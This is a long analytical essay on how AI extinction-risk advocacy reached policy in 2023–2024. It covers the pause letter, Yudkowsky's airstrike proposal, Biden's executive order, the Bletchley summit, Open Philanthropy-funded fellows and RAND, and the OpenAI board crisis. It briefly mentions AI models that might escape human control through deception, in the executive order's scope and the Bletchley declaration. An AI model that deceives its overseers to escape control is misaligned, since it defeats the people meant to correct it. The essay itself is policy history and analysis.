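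The institutional version of the claim needs more steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, describes one in which talk of extinction is supposed to increase hype and investment, which then draw attention from current harms. But ChatGPT could have caused the investment, which in turn caused the fear of extinction. Even if the talk did bring in money, proponents of the claim would still have to show that the money reduced work on current harms.

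### Traces in policy

The distraction argument reached an official text in early 2024. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee also said that catastrophic risks were less likely but could not be ruled out. Its immediate problems included cyberattacks, terrorist content and child sexual abuse material, which are security concerns that show no obvious influence from Gebru and Torres.

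There is no comparable example of a legislature or regulator rejecting an AI proposal because of its supposed descent from eugenics. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, since nobody seems to have published a systematic search for the charge in legislative testimony, committee reports and consultation responses. The press did notice the charge. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, listed the Financial Times, Business Insider and VentureBeat among the outlets that had used or investigated the acronym TESCREAL, and noted that Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter.

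Critics can find more support in company policy. Silva examined the frameworks in which AI developers set out which dangers would make them add safeguards or stop. Most cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but have no threshold for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. Companies may have left discrimination out because existing law already covers some of it, or because the people who wrote the frameworks came from a field that rarely studied it. The second explanation would support the critics even if eugenics had nothing to do with the omission.

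The clearest test of the TESCREAL label was its use against Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who built his reputation over decades of mainstream AI research. In May 2023 he wrote about the danger of "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom. Gebru tweeted that he had "decided to FULLY align himself with the #TESCREAL bundle", as People of Color in Tech reported on 24 May. By that standard, worrying about AI and citing Bostrom was enough to place a scientist in a movement descended from eugenics. The label evidently did not deter governments, since the British government announced that November that Bengio would chair what became the International AI Safety Report.

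## Provocative statements and new messengers in 2023

Bengio had joined the public argument about AI risk two months before Gebru's tweet. Mila, the research institute he founded, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) that on 29 March 2023 he signed a letter asking AI companies to pause their most advanced work. TIME published a far more drastic proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky the same day, and the White House press secretary laughed when a reporter read from it the next day. Seven months later, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI's potential for catastrophic harm. All of this happened within a year of the FTX collapse, so it is a good period to search for signs that the scandal held the ideas back.

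### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed early, and the institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures.

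People could sign the letter for different reasons, because it warned of dangers ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to machine minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". One footnote cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a paper by Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender on the harms of large language models. Another listed eugenics and human cloning among the technologies that society had already paused. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors were not persuaded, and replied within days that the letter focused on imagined future dangers and ignored the harm companies were already doing.

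No leading laboratory announced a pause. But the signatories had also asked for a dedicated AI regulator, tracking of powerful systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks, audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Governments could grant some of these requests without the others, so the list is useful for assessing what they did later.

### What Yudkowsky proposed

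Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, he proposed that governments shut down every large cluster of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and stop all large training runs. They would cap the computing power that anyone, including militaries, could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. An international agreement would keep the work from moving abroad, and its members would track every GPU sold.

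He wrote that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, the members should fear a war less than a breach of the ban, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He said they should also state openly that preventing extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that nuclear-armed allies would run some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

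Opponents shortened this to "bombing data centres" or "nuking data centres", and Vice ran the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that he had never suggested using nuclear weapons. He meant that the allies should destroy the data centre by conventional means even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate, so the other side would be responsible for any nuclear exchange. Three years later, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Yudkowsky (2026) returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He complained that opponents had invented quotations, and added that TIME had given him one day to write the article.

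"Nuking data centres" is false. "Bombing data centres" fairly describes an airstrike, but it leaves out the treaty and the governments, so it could also describe a truck bombing by one man. Vice's headline is cruder than what he wrote, but he did rank preventing extinction above preventing nuclear war. When he quoted that sentence in his clarification, he replaced the ranking with an ellipsis.

In 2026 he explained why he had mentioned force. He said wars have started because one country misjudged what another would fight over, so the members should tell everyone in advance what they would fight over. In his example, North Korea builds an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, and the United States and China warn that they will destroy it with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He also rejected violence by individuals, partly because if someone attacked one executive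 or company, others would buy the same chips and continue the work.

A better objection concerns countries that never signed the treaty. One reader replied to *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* on the effective altruism forum that they knew of no treaty authorising force against a non-member that has attacked nobody. Yudkowsky had cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, but the reader pointed out that the strike was unlawful and that no treaty authorised it. Shapira, who debates critics of AI risk online, defends the proposal by arguing that any strict treaty needs force as a last resort. That is a good answer for countries that sign and then cheat, but it doesn't justify force against countries that never signed, because they have broken no promise. Yudkowsky conceded that such a policy would be extraordinary and did not expect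 governments to adopt it.

### Laughter in the briefing room

Peter Doocy of Fox News raised both documents with the press secretary on 30 March, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). He asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the letter's signatories wanted. Jean-Pierre pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October, and to a "comprehensive process" already under way.

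Doocy then read out the prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that it did not sound good. The room laughed, and so did she. "It sounds crazy," he said. "But is it?" She again referred to the "comprehensive process", a phrase she used five times in all. The next reporter apologised for turning to "a little more serious topic", the detention of an American journalist in Russia. The Independent's headline began with the laugh (Asher, 2023, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means…*).

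The article made the subject easier to laugh at. But before anyone laughed, Jean-Pierre gave Doocy the same answer about the letter as she gave about the article. Nothing in her replies suggests that the letter's signatories would have won a concession if Yudkowsky had not written the article.

### Whether the article hurt the cause

Some people in AI policy thought Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes was among the worst things anyone had done for their cause, and cited the mockery on Twitter, which is poor evidence of what officials thought. Using force against a grave threat is an ordinary idea in Washington's national security circles, and officials had already said that they might answer some cyberattacks with military action. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, published a strategy with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang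 in which rival states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage, up to physical attacks on data centres. Unlike Yudkowsky, they described escalating steps short of an attack and did not tell readers that everyone would otherwise die.

Experiments published in 2022 give little reason to accept the opposite view, that Yudkowsky helped other advocates by making them look moderate. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this idea, which social scientists call a radical flank effect. They found that people supported a moderate group more when a radical group in the same movement used extreme tactics, such as destroying property. Extreme demands alone did not have this effect. Yudkowsky made extreme demands, but he made them by writing for a magazine, which is an ordinary tactic.

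Legislators evidently did not shut out Yudkowsky or his institute, MIRI, after his article. In December 2023 the Senate invited MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, to a closed forum on "doomsday scenarios". Yudkowsky also reports in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that people proposing a national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion. He told them that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from a data centre abroad, and they later added limits on chip exports, though he is the only source for his influence on the proposal. It is impossible to say whether the article also opened the debate, because the pause letter appeared the same day and OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier.

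### Hinton and the one-sentence statement

On 1 May The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, 75, had left Google. He had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the basis of modern AI. He had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise Google or its competitors while he worked at Google. He had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer believed this.

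Hinton had his own reason for worrying. Copies of a digital model can share what each one learns by exchanging the numbers that store it, while people have to explain things to one another slowly. His separate reasoning made him a fairly independent source as well as an eminent one. He also had no career in effective altruism to protect, and journalists could not attribute his opinion to a grant from Bankman-Fried.

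On 30 May, many such people signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 signatories. The organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, said one aim was to bring extinction risk further into the Overton window, the range of ideas considered respectable to discuss. The statement proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about policy could sign it. It could also hide disagreement about the risk. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who signed it, wrote afterwards that he did not think AI threatened humanity with extinction.

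The order of the names shows whom the organisers wanted readers to notice. These are some of the positions in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) as it stood on 31 May:

| Position | Signatory | Description on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio | Professors of computer science |
| 3 to 5 | Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei | Chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic |
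| 22 | Stuart Russell | Professor at Berkeley |
| 64 | Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of Skype |
| 67 | Dustin Moskovitz | Chief executive of Asana |
| 144 | Holden Karnofsky | Co-head of Open Philanthropy |
| 199 and 200 | William MacAskill, Toby Ord | Oxford academics |
| 277 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founder of MIRI |

A later version of the Center for AI Safety's list places Congressman Ted Lieu and Bill Gates seventh and eighth, ahead of people who had signed before them. The descriptions of Tallinn and Moskovitz also did not mention that they were two of the field's most important donors. In the forum discussion *List of notable people who believe in AI x-risk*, a contributor openly advised others to order such lists by the names' likely effect on the audience and not to put Musk at the top.

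Fame explains most of the order of the signatories, since an organiser would have put Hinton above MacAskill in any year. It is harder to explain why Bostrom, whose book had made the subject famous, is missing from the first 370 or so names, where most of the other leading advocates appear. The statement came out less than five months after he apologised for the racist email. The organisers may have left him out to protect the statement, or he may have declined to sign.

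Sunak responded to the statement by assuring the public that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully". He had met Hassabis, Altman and Amodei a week earlier, and the official account of that meeting mentioned existential threats. Jean-Pierre had laughed at the warning only two months before, but she spoke for a different government, and different people were delivering it.

### Witnesses and guests

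Legislators also mostly heard from new people. Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising the AI industry. Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July. Of the six, only Russell had been a prominent public advocate on AI risk since 2014. In September the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began a series of nine closed forums on AI. He invited Musk, Gates, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg to the first, along with union leaders and civil rights advocates.

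Famous scientists and executives had become the main speakers on AI risk, but the older network of organisations that effective altruists had built and funded was still invited to policy discussions. In June the British government chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who was 193rd on the May list, to lead its new AI taskforce. The government's guest list for its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November included Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and the Centre for the Governance of AI. It also included critics of the network, such as the AI Now Institute, but not MIRI or Bostrom's institute.

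### From attention to rules

On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. That threshold was about five times outside estimates of the computing used to train GPT-4. The models covered included any that might escape human control through deception. The Blueprint that Jean-Pierre had cited in March contained no similar provisions.

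The order acted on two of the pause letter's requests by introducing a form of tracking for powerful models and large computing clusters and by telling officials to work on watermarks. It created no new regulator or liability rule and did not stop anyone from training a model. The reporting requirement was binding, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

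The Bletchley summit followed on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration, as did the European Union. They recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named problems of control as one source. The declaration placed no duties on companies. Britain turned Hogarth's taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced an institute of its own.

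| Date in 2023 | Event | Step of uptake |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March | Pause letter and TIME article | None directly |
| 30 March | White House briefing | Official attention, though brief |
| 1 May | News that Hinton had left Google | None directly |
| 16 May and 25 July | Senate hearings | Official attention |
| 30 May | One-sentence statement | None directly, but the prime minister responded |
| From 13 September | Senate forums | Official attention |
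| 30 October | US executive order | Official text, with a narrow binding duty to report |
| 1 and 2 November | Bletchley summit | Official text and public institutions |

### The charge of self-interest

At the May hearing, Altman proposed that a government agency license the most capable AI models. A rich company could easily afford a licence that might ruin a small competitor, so critics suspected that the heads of the leading laboratories were warning of extinction to get rules that would protect their firms. In October, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying to capture the regulation of their industry. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's AI research team, argued that large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

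There was some basis for the suspicion. TIME reported in June that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. Eight of the first twenty people on the May list worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The absences from the list also fit the theory fairly well. Meta released its models for others to download, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. CIO Dive found no signatories from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, or from its partner Amazon. But the head of Stability AI, which was best known for giving its models away, was 37th on the list.

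Altman had also written in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Senator Richard Blumenthal read a version of this back to him at the hearing. Altman told the senators that he did not want licensing to burden small companies and open-source developers working below the threshold. He could sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that suited OpenAI, so the charge gives more reason to distrust his policy proposals than to distrust his warning.

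LeCun had an interest too, since strict licensing would have hurt Meta's open models. A legislator who distrusted anyone paid by a company could ignore both men and listen to Hinton, who had given up his job, or to Bengio, a university professor. Biden's order introduced a reporting duty instead of licensing, and the duty applied to the largest developers but not to their small competitors.

### A weak shock or a stronger wave

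Uptake was far higher in November 2023 than when FTX collapsed, but the scandal could still have reduced it if ChatGPT and the scientists increased it by more.

There is little sign that organisations with ties to FTX did worse than those without. If the scandal had seriously damaged access, they should have, even while interest in AI was rising. The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million from FTX in 2022. Lawyers for the bankrupt company went to court over that money in October 2023, days before the summit, but the group kept its invitation. The FTX estate was still a large shareholder in Anthropic when Amodei testified in July.

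Officials had not forgotten the FTX fraud either. Bankman-Fried's trial ran through October, and the jury convicted him on 2 November, the last day of the Bletchley summit. Newspapers covered the fraud heavily in the same week that both governments took their biggest steps on AI. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) writes in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that the movement briefly faded from view after FTX fell. If so, people heard its name less often, but organisations it had funded kept meeting ministers.

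ChatGPT and the scientists partly overlap as explanations, because the new models had helped to change Hinton's mind. Together they gave officials a reason to act that was unrelated to effective altruism. They could also have hidden losses of money or openness that would not show up in guest lists. But the evidence suggests that FTX's collapse had only a weak effect on access and official texts, since a strong effect should have kept at least some of FTX's former grantees out of Bletchley Park.

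## Reporting on funded advisers and the OpenAI board crisis, 2023 to 2024

AI safety groups kept their access to officials after FTX collapsed, and by the autumn of 2023 journalists were asking who paid for that access. Politico ran a series on the subject. Its main article, Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), published on 13 October, described congressional advisers whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety. Five weeks later OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and commentators blamed effective altruism within days.

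Both stories were more closely tied to AI policy than Bankman-Fried's fraud was, though neither was about a crime. They concerned people who were helping to write the rules or overseeing a company that the rules would cover.

### How the Horizon fellowship worked

The advisers came from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places AI and biosecurity specialists in the US government and in think tanks. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, fewer than 1% of new AI PhD graduates enter government, where hiring is slow and pay is low.

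Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows. Horizon's founders ran the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they set up their own organisation and could pay the fellows directly. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, told Bordelon that even then the funder had no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. Horizon did that work, although its director, Remco Zwetsloot, said it did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. The offices that took the fellows decided what they worked on.

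Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But in a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy had written that the fellowship would consider people who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy also wrote there that it welcomed ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. By October 2023 the wording about shared interests no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship. The denial and the suspicion could both be fair, because a programme can attract like-minded people without testing their beliefs.

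The legal basis was the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which, as Bordelon described it, lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows working in Congress or federal agencies. Senator Ted Cruz noted in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) that agencies do not have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office. Outsiders therefore had no central official list of agency workers paid by other organizations.

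### What Politico found in Washington and London

Bordelon counted more than a dozen Horizon AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to lead on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing that the government license advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on the House and Senate committees that handle science and technology. Photographs showed at least two fellows inside Schumer's first closed forum on AI.

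Open Philanthropy also paid for much of the outside expertise that these offices used. It had funded the creation of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and gave the center another $42 million in 2021. In the spring of 2023, it gave $15.5 million to the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that advises the government.

Politico had published a British counterpart a month earlier, in which Laurie Clarke reported on "Silicon Valley doomers" shaping Rishi Sunak's plans for AI. Bordelon wrote that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. That seems too strong, since an investor ran the government's AI taskforce and its summit at Bletchley Park included the movement's critics. In late December, a much cruder version of the argument appeared in Spiked. *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about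 AI* (2023), an opinion piece, declared that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" and traced their respectability to money from Dustin Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. Between Clarke's article and Spiked's, Sunak had held his summit and made the taskforce permanent, so Clarke's reporting evidently did not deter him.

### The critics and the replies

David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, thought that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide their ties to Open Philanthropy. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby using a supposedly independent foundation to pay for foreign policy staff. Horizon named its fellows and their host offices on its website, where Bordelon found many of them, so the arrangement was not secret. But to learn of the connection, someone meeting a senator's aide would have had to look up the aide, then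 Horizon, then Horizon's donors. Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy, which made the criticism harder to dismiss.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that talk of extinction would steer Congress away from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Congress gives technology so little time that it may have only one chance to legislate. His point about limited time is a better argument than the claim that ordinary people cannot worry about two things at once, which experiments have since undermined. RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Neither side pointed to a bill on present harms that had gained or lost support because of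 a fellow.

The most specific accusation was that the network would help large AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had made a large grant to OpenAI. A senior Open Philanthropy employee sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the placements a conflict of interest. Raji feared that the network's experts would promote licensing, which few companies besides the existing leaders could afford.

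Levine answered that rules for the most advanced models would burden only companies with vast resources, not small ones. That holds for a start-up that doesn't want to build such a model, but one that does would also have to pay for the licence. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to his philanthropy. This answers the charge of greed, but he presumably still wanted the company to succeed, so the conflict of interest remained. The theory also does not easily explain why Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, tweeted in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

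Stretton thought congressional fellows should not work on any issue in which their funder has a policy interest. Such a rule would affect many organisations besides Horizon. In December, Bordelon reported that technology companies including Google and Microsoft were also funding key congressional staff in the AI debate. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) noted that five big technology companies had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 23 times Horizon's first grant. Comparing the amounts is imperfect, though, because fellows are themselves among the congressional staff whom lobbyists have to persuade.

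Bordelon's article is strong evidence of access but weaker evidence of influence. He documented who paid whom and where the fellows worked, but did not identify a clause that a fellow had put into a bill. Heinrich's and Blumenthal's offices said the senators made their own decisions, as Senate offices routinely do. Young's office said its fellow worked mostly on biotechnology.

### RAND and the executive order

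There is better evidence that RAND had influence. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had founded CSET and worked on technology in the Biden White House. In September 2023 he became a trustee of the body that helps oversee Anthropic. That April, his colleague Jeff Alstott had emailed several people a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the plan was not final.

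President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. The week before, Matheny had told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" a major executive action the White House was about to take, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. In December, Politico reported that Alstott and others had sent the White House substantial drafts, especially for the section requiring companies to report on their most powerful models. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND also defended the work as part of its normal job of conducting and sharing research, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023).

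In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz wrote that the order contained all six policies Alstott had recommended to a Senate subcommittee in September. If so, a think tank with money from Open Philanthropy helped put ideas about catastrophic AI risk into an official text less than a year after FTX collapsed.

It is less clear that the money was responsible. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the Biden White House, so they already had contacts among officials. RAND said its rules prevented any funder from influencing its conclusions, although Open Philanthropy had left Matheny free to spend the grants as he chose. The order also fell short of what Alstott had wanted in April, since it required companies to report on their models but not to obtain a licence to build them.

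### Why OpenAI's board dismissed Altman

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and its legal purpose was to develop AI safely for the benefit of humanity. In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for the company, and Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley did not. Toner and McCauley had worked in the effective altruism movement, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*.

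On 17 November the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman as directors. It said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board, but gave no examples. Brockman quit, and much of the staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. Sutskever had been central to the dismissal, but signed a letter asking for Altman's return. On 21 November the company agreed to take Altman back, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

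Because the board stayed silent, others suggested motives for Altman's dismissal. On 20 November Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, noted that a start-up run by a man named Sam had also collapsed the previous November. *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, attributed the dismissal to safety fears that came from the movement. Two days later, the headline of the Wall Street Journal's *Altman firing showed influence of effective altruism* (2023) also mentioned the movement's supposed view that AI development must slow down. The news site Semafor counted three directors with deep ties to effective altruism and called its followers "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame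 for the OpenAI Debacle?* quoted that line and disputed the diagnosis.

Two or even three directors out of six could not have outvoted the rest, so the movement cannot explain the decision by itself. Later inquiries supported the reason the board had given. In December OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, and that worries about product safety, the speed of OpenAI's work or its finances had not prompted it. It also found that the board had acted within its powers but had rushed, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct had not made dismissal necessary.

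OpenAI stood to benefit from a finding that its products were not the problem, and it published only the summary of the inquiry. The inquiry was also supposed to settle whether the company could trust Altman. Bret Taylor, the new chair, announced the findings together with Altman's return to the board, the Los Angeles Times reported in *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

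The summary can be checked against sworn testimony from May 2026, when a court heard Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Toner cited a "pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). She said the process started when Sutskever came to her with his own concerns. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* added that he had been weighing his concerns for about a year. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology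 chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the outcome did not depend on whether the board had been right to fire Altman. Two of OpenAI's own senior executives made some of the harshest accusations against him, which matters more in assigning blame. Little evidence supports the story that effective altruists removed Altman to slow AI down.

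Concern about AI risk may still have influenced the board indirectly. A director who thinks a company could build something extremely dangerous has more reason to worry when its chief executive is evasive. In May 2024, Toner and McCauley drew on the episode in The Economist to warn against relying on AI companies to govern themselves.

In October, critics accused effective altruists of placing staff in Congress to protect OpenAI, and in November they accused them of almost destroying it. Both accusations could be true of a loose movement whose members disagree, but critics seldom tried to reconcile them. In his letter to RAND, for example, Cruz presented McCauley, who held a part-time post there, as a link between RAND and OpenAI, although she had left OpenAI's board because the attempt to remove its chief executive had failed.

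### Congress and the AI Safety Institute

On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that develops technical standards. The letter was about how NIST's new US AI Safety Institute would fund research. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, lists the signatories. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that the lawmakers were concerned about grants to outside organisations and the transparency of their research. Politico connected the letter to a possible grant to RAND, and reported that the lawmakers had criticised NIST for not announcing a competition for the money.

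This is the clearest official response to concerns about who received AI safety money, and it came from supporters of the institute. Three of the six signers (Zoe Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte) requested another $10 million for the institute ten weeks later, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), from Rep. Haley Stevens's office. They evidently wanted NIST to award grants fairly while continuing its work on AI safety. The House Science Committee also had a Horizon fellow on its staff when Bordelon's article appeared, but its leaders still wrote the letter.

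Four senators had requested the same sum in January, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). They were Heinrich, Rounds and Young, whom Bordelon had named as hosts of Horizon fellows, and Maria Cantwell, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, which had hired its fellow permanently. A critic could attribute the request to the fellows' influence. But if Bordelon's article had made ties to Horizon embarrassing, these senators had more reason than most to keep quiet about AI safety, and three months after it appeared they were publicly requesting more AI safety funding.

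In March 2024, Schumer announced up to $10 million for the institute. The same day, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity, and objected to a rushed hiring process. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation", but did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many employees had threatened to resign.

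Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work the executive order had given the institute, which included chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Kaushik also understood why NIST's scientists were uneasy, since they were used to measuring things that exist and now had to evaluate hypothetical dangers. He said he hoped the commerce secretary would reconsider the appointment if it would drive out the agency's best scientists.

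On 16 April, Gina Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety, one of five new members of the institute's leadership, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. If the threats were real, his association with effective altruism caused him trouble inside the agency but did not prevent his appointment. The executive order's tight deadlines probably helped, because Raimondo needed people who could test advanced models and few were available.

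### Cruz takes up the reporting

On 1 July 2024 Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opened an inquiry into outside funding for AI staff at four agencies, announced in the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. The White House had boasted of completing more than 100 actions related to the executive order, as Axios' *Scoop* (2024) noted, but agencies had hired only about 150 people for AI work. Cruz suspected that fellows paid by outside funders had done the rest. He asked each agency for details of such staff, but offered little evidence that they had done much of the work. He mentioned in his own letter that ordinary civil servants could have done it alongside their other duties.

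The accusation had changed since Bordelon made it. In his letter to the Commerce Department, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, Cruz cited Bordelon for the claim that fellows might serve their funders. He also claimed that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of "his fellows" in the National Security Council and two departments, citing a New York Post article about effective altruists "secretly placing followers" in the White House. The letter did not mention Horizon or its denial that it pursued particular policies.

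By September, in the letter to RAND, Cruz was calling Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It was a foundation funded by a couple who had invested in one of them. He also described all of RAND's 2023 money from Open Philanthropy as funding for AI risk, although Bordelon had reported that $10 million of it was for biosecurity. Much of the letter accused RAND of helping the administration censor conservatives on social media, which had nothing to do with extinction risk.

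FedScoop reported that in November he asked the Justice Department whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that began inside Bostrom's institute at Oxford, should have registered as a foreign agent. He asked because the centre had commented on US policy and planned a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute.

These letters are a clear case of attack by association, but their effect is uncertain. Cruz was in the minority and could not compel answers on his own. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, as Cruz would have wished, but many Republicans already opposed it as excessive regulation. That objection did not depend on RAND having sent the White House a draft.

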